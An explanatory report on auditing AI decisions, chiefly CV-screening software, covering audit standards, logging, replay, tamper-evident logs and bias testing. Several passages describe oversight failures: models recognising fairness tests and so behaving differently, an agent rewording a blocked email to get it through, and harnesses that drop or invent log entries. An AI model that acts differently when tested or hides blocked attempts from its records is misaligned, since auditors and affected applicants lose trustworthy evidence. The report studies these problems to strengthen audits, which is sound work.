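# Auditing AI decisions in high-stakes uses, and why AI systems cannot be relied on to audit themselves

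## What an audit of an AI decision is, and why such decisions are opaque

In an audit of an AI decision, an examiner uses trustworthy evidence to check how an AI system reached the decision and whether, by a stated standard, it should have decided that way. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which obliged directors to give investors audited financial statements. Modern auditing also has roots in the workplace safety audits that followed when 19th-century British workers organised for better conditions. Auditors turned to AI systems once employers, lenders and hospitals began to rely on software to sort applicants, borrowers and patients. They face two difficulties with these systems that they would not face with a ledger. It is hard to see how the systems work, and those who seem best placed to look (the company that built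 the system, and perhaps the model itself) are the ones under examination.

### One rejected application

Suppose a logistics company advertises a planning job and 1,000 people apply. Software reads each CV and scores it, and a recruiter opens only the CVs that score above a cut-off. One applicant, with four years' experience and several of the listed skills, receives a rejection the same evening.

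The applicant wants to know whether a machine took part, what information it used, whether that information was correct and what would have changed the result. The employer wants to know whether high scorers turn out to be good planners and whether it could lose a lawsuit over the product it bought. A regulator asks whether, across all 1,000 cases, groups such as women or older people clear the cut-off less often than others, and whether the employer can justify the gap. Someone investigating the rejection like an air crash would want the sequence of events: which version of the software ran, what text it received, what the cut-off was, what the recruiter saw on the screen, and whether the same fault has turned other people away.

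Real applicants are already asking such questions in court. In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software vets candidates for large employers including Microsoft and PayPal. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold uses hidden AI to collect sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and to score them from 0 to 5. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that the company broke the law by giving applicants no chance to view and correct that information. Even with full answers to the applicants' questions, the regulator would still not know how the software treats women as a group.

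### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object (the thing examined), a standard, evidence, an auditor and a finding. Mökander describes a structured process for checking whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined standards, regulations or norms. The standard is often a law, but *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, also allows for an organisation's own policies and the plan of a particular project. It lists independence and an evidence-based approach among the principles of auditing. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an effective external audit must reach a finding, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people who rely on it can act.

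At the logistics company, the object of the audit might be the scoring software as the recruiter used it for this vacancy, and the standard might be a written company rule that the software may consider only job-related information. An outside firm examines the inputs and the scores, then reports that the software broke the rule by marking applicants down for gaps in employment.

An evaluation, unlike an audit, does not need a standard to judge its results against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For example, an evaluation might find that software agrees with experienced recruiters on 82% of CVs. That result supports an audit finding only if someone has settled what figure is good enough, and for what use.

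Monitoring is measurement that continues while the system is in service. It matters to auditors because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when developers change the model or the software around it. They want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An explanation gives a reason for a decision. "The score was low because of a ten-month gap" may be a true explanation of a rejection that the employer's own rules forbid. An auditor can use an explanation as evidence after checking it, but the explanation alone doesn't show whether the decision was acceptable.

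In practice people use "audit" loosely, and much of what they call AI auditing is closer to evaluation. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions for an audit from aerospace: the auditors are independent outsiders, they follow a systematic and traceable process under a recognised standard, and they test at the level where the requirement applies, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. They also reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. They found large gaps between these documents and the three conditions, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit approach without applying an existing one.

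### One decision, a pattern of decisions, or an organisation

To investigate the applicant's complaint about one decision, an auditor needs a record of the CV as the software read it, the score, the cut-off and the recruiter's action. The regulator is concerned with the system's pattern of decisions, which an auditor studies through a large number of outcomes, real or staged. Social scientists were auditing patterns of decisions long before AI. Mökander recounts a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés that were alike except for the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers did not need access to employers' files to find this. An auditor can also examine the organisation around the system, asking who chose the cut-off, who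 may override a score, and what staff do when an applicant complains.

A finding about one of these objects does not carry over to another. Suppose the logistics company's software passes 30% of men and 30% of women. The regulator finds no gap, but the applicant may have failed only because the software misread a date. A lower pass rate for women would not show that any particular woman deserved an interview. Good written procedures do not show whether pass rates are equal or whether a particular decision was right, and Mökander notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking that creates a false sense of security.

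Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions about a whole that someone draws from examining a part. Davis and colleagues give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software and put it into service without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering its errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in training. Davis and colleagues also cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and only 3% at the full system.

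### Who audits, and with what access

Auditors in other industries sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply this scheme to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, as an in-house AI ethics team might. In a second-party audit, the customer, or someone the customer hires, examines what a supplier has delivered. For example, a city buying facial recognition software could check it for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the product, as when the US Food and Drug Administration examines a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

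The labels are least helpful for a consultant whom a developer pays to audit its product. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call this a third-party audit, while others would deny that it counts as external oversight because the developer is paying. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as second-party and keeps "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. A simpler definition is that an external audit is done by a party that is neither the developer, which builds the system, nor the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. How much the auditor's fee biases the result is a separate question to ask of every external audit. Timing also matters, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out, because when outsiders come in only after deployment, harm can spread before anyone fixes the fault.

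"Self-audit" can mean two things. In an organisational self-audit, a developer or deployer audits its own system. Its staff can read the logs, rerun the software and interview colleagues, but they may have reasons to soften what they find. In a model self-audit, an AI model explains, checks or grades its own decisions, as when a recruiter asks a chatbot why it ranked someone low. The model may not have reliable information about what produced its answer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) observes that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, are now audited and increasingly act as auditors too. It puts an agent's own account of its conduct in the lowest of its four grades of evidence. A company that has a model grade its own output and then reports the grades as an internal review is doing both kinds of self-audit,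 so both concerns apply.

What an auditor can establish also depends on their access to the system. The usual terms for the kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, for instance by submitting pairs of CVs that differ in one line. With white-box access, the auditor can also retrain the model and inspect its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of deployment. Casper and colleagues argue for white-box and outside-the-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

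### Three meanings of transparency

Laws and companies promise "transparency" in at least three senses. One is disclosure that AI was involved. New European Union rules on such disclosure took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a notice from the Union's diplomatic service, they are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A second sense is giving reasons for a decision. PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, says such an explanation should be timely and suit its audience, since a layperson, a regulator and a researcher need different things. A third is traceability, the ability to follow a decision back through the software version, the data and the human actions that produced it. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, names traceability,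 explainability and awareness of AI in a single sentence, which makes them easy to confuse.

The logistics company could provide any of these without the others. A line at the foot of the advertisement might disclose the software without explaining why the applicant was rejected. A letter might cite "insufficient experience" when the software responded to something else. The vendor might hold a complete log that neither the applicant nor the employer sees. Employers can understand the software as little as applicants do, and for this reason the Act's Recital 72 calls for developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work.

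### How a model turns an input into a decision

Two kinds of model do most of this work. A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts, which engineers call features, and computes a number. Suppose the logistics company's model uses years of experience, the number of listed skills that appear in the CV, and months out of work:

z = −3 + 0.4 × years + 0.5 × skills − 0.05 × gap months

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score between 0 and 1, and the company sets the cut-off at 0.5. The applicant has four years' experience and three of the skills, and the software has found a ten-month gap. That gives z = −3 + 1.6 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a score of about 0.40, so the recruiter never opens the file. But if there was no gap, and the software had failed to read the dates of one job, the correct z is 0.1 and the score is about 0.52, which passes. In that case the formula worked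 as its makers intended, and the error occurred earlier, when the software read the dates.

A training program sets the four numbers in the formula by adjusting them until the scores for past applicants fit past outcomes as closely as possible. If the recorded outcome is whether a recruiter invited the person to interview, the model will reproduce the habits of past recruiters, which may or may not favour good planners. Many scoring models in use are larger. Some add up the results of hundreds of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. In such a model, the effect of a ten-month gap on the score depends on the other answers.

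A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes text as input rather than a fixed list of features. The text might contain the job advertisement, the CV and an instruction to rate the candidate from 0 to 5. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long row of numbers. The model then combines these rows through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of learned weights, to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

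The decision is one of those tokens. If the model gives "2" a probability of 60% and "3" a probability of 40%, and the software draws at random according to those probabilities, a candidate who needs a 3 will fail 60% of the time with the same CV. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, which is working that becomes part of the text they use to compute the answer. When the recruiter later asks for a reason, the model generates it the same way, token by token, from text that now includes the "2". This process does not guarantee that the stated reason matches what made "2" likely.

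### Why publishing the code is not enough

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in systems like these. The first is secrecy. Companies and governments hide how their systems work to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming the result. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and form of learned models. Burrell gave the example of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits without dividing the task into steps that people would recognise, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

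Publishing the code removes only some of the secrecy. The program that trains the company's scoring model might be fifty lines long, and those lines would be the same whether the past decisions in its training data were fair or biased. The four learned numbers, the cut-off and the faulty reading of a date decided the applicant's case, and none of them appears in the training code. Publishing those too would end the secrecy, but the applicant might still not understand them. With a formula this small, an expert could explain the rejection completely in a few minutes.

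The same expert would make much less progress with a large language model. Several developers let anyone download their models' weights, so those weights are not secret, and many engineers know how to run the models. An engineer who also had the exact input and settings could recompute the probability of that "2", but the calculation would involve billions of multiplications, and no single weight in it stands for "gap in employment". Researchers have methods that recover some of what such a network computes. Burrell's third source of opacity is thus a matter of degree. It is absent from the four-number formula, noticeable in a model built from hundreds of trees, and severe in a language model, even when all its weights are public.

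## The records needed to reconstruct a decision

Even someone who knows how a model works cannot explain one of its decisions without knowing the inputs. If the logistics company kept only the applicant's score, nobody could find the misread date a year later.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same problem at an imaginary bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later say the product is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. At many organisations, staff would have to piece this together from configuration files, engineers' tools and email threads.

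### What to store

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs at least the exact input, the model version, the instructions and settings, anything the system looked up, the output, the decision threshold, the action a person took, and the time of each step.

The input is the text or numbers the model received, which may differ from what the applicant sent. For a language model, it also includes everything else in the same request. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of language models that screen CVs, gave four models pairs of CVs to compare. All four picked the stronger CV significantly more often when it came second. If an employer files each CV separately without recording the order, its records omit part of what caused the model's choice.

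A product name does not identify a model version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. Many providers also offer dated versions, and the record should include the date of the version used. It should also include the version of the surrounding software, such as the program that extracts dates from CVs.

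The instructions are the standing text that the vendor or employer puts in front of every CV. The settings include the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. If the system fetched a document or called a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, the record needs a copy of the result, because a web page may have changed by the time anyone looks again.

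The record of the output needs to include the full text, the score and any reasoning trace, although a trace may not reflect what produced the score. It also needs to include the threshold, because a score means little without it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the thresholds ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 depending on the model, so a score of 60 could be a pass or a fail.

An auditor needs to know what the recruiter saw and did, including that the recruiter never opened the file. Timestamps let the auditor match these records with other events. If someone raised the cut-off that afternoon, the auditor can tell whether the applicant was scored before or after the change, and who authorised it.

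### Running the case again

With a good record, an auditor can attempt a replay, which means running the stored case through the same system again. This works well for the company's formula because it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The applicant's stored figures always give 0.40, so any other result would mean that the record or the formula was wrong. The auditor can then set the gap to zero, get 0.52, and show that the misread date caused the rejection.

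Replay is much less reliable for a hosted language model, which the employer uses over the internet and which runs on a provider's computers. One reason is that the software samples each token at random according to its probability. If the applicant's "2" had a probability of 60%, about four replays in ten will give a different score. Setting the temperature to zero should solve this, since the software then always picks the most likely token.

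In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Providers batch many customers' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. The last digits of an applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

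Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there. Small numerical differences between runs cause this kind of divergence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Results are therefore hardest to reproduce for borderline candidates, who have the most reason to dispute them.

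### How much hosted models vary

In October 2026, Suzuki measured this variation on a task close to auditing (*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*). Large language models read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether each met a requirement, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quoting evidence. Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, for 14 deployments in total. Each deployment received 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days.

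None of the 14 gave the same output every time, and 12 changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Within a single day, the number of prompts with a changed verdict ranged from 0 to 18 of the 70. The cited evidence changed more often than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. On one prompt it answered "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing different studies from the same document. One Google model kept the same verdicts within each day but changed one or two overnight, which a one-day test would have missed.

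Much of this variation may come from ordinary sampling that customers cannot switch off, since 12 of the 14 deployments rejected or ignored the temperature setting. Suzuki did not try to separate the causes or check which verdicts were right, and Suzuki's company built the stable alternative that the paper describes. But an auditor trying to replay a decision faces this variation whatever its cause.

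### Models that change or disappear

A provider may also change the system without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and tracked the probabilities of the first token in each response. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

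Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none lets outsiders verify that the model answering requests is the one used in the developer's published safety tests. They did find a working remedy at Replicate, a hosting company, which labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available.

Old versions of a model can become unavailable. OpenAI, for example, stops accepting requests for a model through its standard service after the model's shutdown date. A *Deprecation notice* to its customers set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several preview models, some dated March 2025, sixteen months earlier. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, must keep their technical records for at least ten years.

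An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running a downloadable model itself, with software that always adds numbers in the same order. With this software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical, and Suzuki's system reproduced 776 assessments exactly across restarts, days and machines. When Suzuki moved the system to a different type of GPU, the processor that runs the model, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed, so the record should include the hardware too. The software made Suzuki's test take 18% longer, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

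When an exact replay is impossible, the stored output is still evidence of what happened. Repeated runs can also show how close the decision was. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that compared pairs of answers reversed about one verdict in seven when asked again. If an auditor finds that the same CV passes in four runs out of ten, the employer has to justify rejecting someone based largely on chance.

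### What a tamper-evident log proves

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record since it was made. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use. In a chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

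Suppose the logistics company logs three events, with hashes shortened here to four invented characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:02, CV read, gap of 10 months | (fixed starting value) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 18:03, score 0.40, cut-off 0.50 | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | 18:10, rejection sent | b05a | e29d |

Later, someone at the company changes the score in entry 2 to 0.30 to make the rejection look less close. An auditor recomputes the hashes in order. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives 41f8 instead of b05a, which exposes the edit. To hide it, the editor would have to replace b05a with 41f8. That would change the hash of entry 3, so they would have to replace that hash and every later one in the log.

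Anyone who controls the whole log can do that in moments. The chain therefore exposes tampering by the log's keeper only if an outsider holds a recent hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, lets operators copy the latest hash to external storage that nobody can overwrite. If an outside party received e29d that evening, a rewritten log would end in a different hash, which would reveal the edit.

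This proves that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received the hash, but not that they were true or complete. Entry 1 was false when the software wrote it, because there was no ten-month gap, yet the chain still verifies. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent by changing its harness, the program that runs the model and writes the log. The changed harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain verified on all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, states that it does not guarantee the log is complete.

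It helped to keep a second record that the harness did not write. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model separately and compared the two accounts. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. By contrast, human readers who saw only the harness's log spotted 37% of altered records in a related test. In hiring, the applicant's own copy of the CV can serve as a second record of the input, but not of what the software did with it.

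### Decisions spread over many steps

Using an AI agent makes a decision harder to reconstruct. Suppose the logistics company replaces its scoring software with an agent that searches a job site, asks a second agent to check qualifications, ranks the candidates and emails the rejections. Each rejection now depends on dozens of steps run on several companies' computers.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that leaving out a single field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. For example, if a recruiter must approve every rejection, a log of every email without the approvals cannot show whether the agent complied. The log also needs to include failed attempts, because an agent may have an email blocked, reword it and then get approval. A log of the final email alone would make it look as if nothing had been blocked.

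Auditors also need identifiers that link the recorded steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each entry include a number for the whole task and another for the step that triggered the entry, so that a reader can follow a request from agent to agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that ordinary login credentials cannot connect an agent's activity on different services or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for an identifier for each running copy, since two copies of one model may do different things.

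Current practice is well behind these proposals. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost information even when the researchers did not interfere with it. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs. Of 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, who could not have told which ones they were.

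Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show what better records would allow. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor has logs from the agent, from the server that issues approvals and from the mail gateway that every message must pass through. One email has a confirmation click in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, and if the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict. The gateway also recorded four emails where the agent's signed log has three. Proving the claim takes far more evidence than disproving it, because the auditor must account for every email. Zhao adds that the EU AI Act's logging duty does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

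Checking each action before it runs and writing a protected record adds little delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues. Coordination between companies is a harder problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that directs the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent, but that company may have no right to see its partners' logs.

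### Privacy and deletion

A complete record of 1,000 applications contains 1,000 people's addresses, careers and perhaps illnesses. Keeping it for years risks leaking that information. Some applicants will also ask the company to delete their data, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

*aiAuthZ* addresses the last problem by putting a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and storing the content itself beside the chain in encrypted form. The operator can erase the encrypted text and the chain still verifies. Ojewale and colleagues similarly put hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. These designs preserve the proof that a decision took place, but the auditor still loses the evidence when the content is erased. The company could then prove that it scored someone 0.40 at 18:03, but nobody could replay the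 case or find the misread date unless another copy of the input survived.

The remaining choice is how long to keep the content. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers store complete logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation begins, and share more with investigators than they publish. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and the paper suggests restricting who qualifies for them. A rejected applicant may not learn for months that software was involved in the decision, so a default period protects applicants only if it is long enough for them to find out and complain.

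## Testing a system through its inputs and outputs

An auditor who has no logs and cannot look inside the model can still compare the system's inputs with its outputs. In paired testing, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in one attribute and compares the decisions. In outcome analysis, the auditor collects decisions about real people and compares how often the system selects people from each group.

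The two methods can give different answers about the same system. The logistics company's formula uses only years of experience, skills and months out of work, so two CVs that differ only in the name will always get the same score. But if the women who apply have longer gaps on average, perhaps because more of them took time off to raise children, fewer of them will clear the cut-off. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that US civil rights law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means that a process that looks neutral produces substantially different outcomes for different groups. Paired testing is better at finding disparate treatment, and outcome analysis is better at finding disparate impact.

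### Paired testing

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a paired test of language models that screen job applicants. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers showed each of 14 models one candidate at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

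Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers carry information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs (5.8%). Only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 of these, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The gap in "yes" rates is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

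If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and the split would be close to 698 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from even, where b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

By chance alone, this number would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so 186 is very strong evidence that the names mattered. Hosted models can change their answers between runs even at temperature zero, the setting used here, but this noise should affect both names equally and would not produce a lopsided split.

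None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points, after a correction for the number of models tested. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points in 2023 to favouring Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and by March 2026 the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

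Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutral. They did not test this explanation, and their evidence for the old bias comes from a single 2023 model. An employer can learn little about a new model version from a paired test of the version it replaced.

### How the test affects the result

A later paired test found even less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests were about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and the paired applications differed only in the name. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants together. Chance alone would make about two of the 36 planned comparisons between groups look significant, so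 the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the comparisons remained significant after the correction.

A result like this is reassuring only if the test could have detected a real bias. To check, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and reran their analysis. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Large biases are therefore unlikely in these models, but small ones remain possible. More data can make small effects detectable. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the applications, found a small effect, with the names of white men scoring lowest, that the same design could not detect with half the data.

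Models can also recognise a paired test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. These ties are weak evidence of fairness, because the models also gave ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked in a separate session what the hobby and neighbourhood requests were for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. Real applicants do not arrive in identical sets of four, so the ties are also weak evidence of how a model would rank them. To avoid this problem, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across many sets. The models then volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

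In these disguised rankings, the first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect the researchers measured. An auditor who always listed the white-named applicant first could mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

The result of an audit also depends on which inputs are varied. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Besides names, titles and pronouns, they changed some descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five mostly older models estimated salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the two kinds of cue separately. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable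 effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Both effects matter if real men and women describe themselves differently, but an employer would fix them in different ways.

### Comparing selection rates

Outcome analysis starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a system recommends 45% of women and 60% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

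A low ratio can also arise by chance, so the gap has to be statistically significant as well. The usual check is a pooled two-sample z-test, which Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, set out as follows. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants in the group of concern, and s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the most selected group. The pooled rate p is the selection rate of both groups together:

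p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of the second formula is the typical gap that chance would produce if the system treated both groups alike. A z of 1.96 or more means the observed gap is at least about twice that size. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Adverse impact requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

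Suppose one vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. The two jobs come from an illustration in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a news page from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The numbers are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.75, against white applicants | 6.9 |
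| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67, against Black applicants | 6.3 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.0 | 0 |

For the finance job, the pooled rate is 500 / 1,000, or 0.5. The typical gap due to chance is √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/500 + 1/500)], or about 0.032. The observed gap is 0.20, so z is 0.20 / 0.032, or about 6.3. The finance job shows adverse impact against Black applicants, and the warehouse job against white applicants. An auditor who combines the two jobs sees equal rates and finds no adverse impact.

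The test can miss the same problem when few people apply. If only 30 people from each group apply for the finance job and the rates stay the same, the system recommends 12 Black applicants and 18 white applicants. The ratio is still 0.67, but z falls to about 1.5, too low for the test to detect the gap. With 50 people in each group, z reaches 2.0, just high enough to detect it. An employer with few applicants can therefore pass this test for years with a system that would fail it at a larger company.

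In very large samples, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant. If a system recommends 58% of 10,000 people in one group and 60% of 10,000 in another, z is about 2.9, although the impact ratio is 0.97. The 0.8 threshold keeps small gaps like this from counting as adverse impact.

The four-fifths rule may lose its official status. It comes from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's guide to the agency's plans, the EEOC also proposes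 to drop related record-keeping requirements. Auditors could still do the same calculation, but they may find it harder to get the data.

### The pymetrics case

The best evidence on outcome analysis comes from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor. Applicants to its clients played short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of people chosen at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more meant "recommend".

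Before 2026, the published evidence about these models was favourable. In a 2023 white paper, pymetrics stated that it removed bias from all its algorithms. Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University had already checked how it did so, examining the company's source code and data in the summer of 2020 with funding from pymetrics. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the resulting 2021 paper, though the paper states that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

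Wilson and colleagues asked whether pymetrics followed its own rule of deploying a model only if its impact ratio was above 0.8 on a test group. The test group typically contained more than 10,000 people from the company's database, with equal proportions from each protected group. The auditors concluded that the software applied the rule and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and cheating. Bommasani and colleagues note that the auditors inspected seven models. The audit did not cover the company's checks on real applicants after deployment.

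Researchers from pymetrics later published selection rates for real applicants and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US law. They pooled all applications to all employers, as in the bottom row of the table above.

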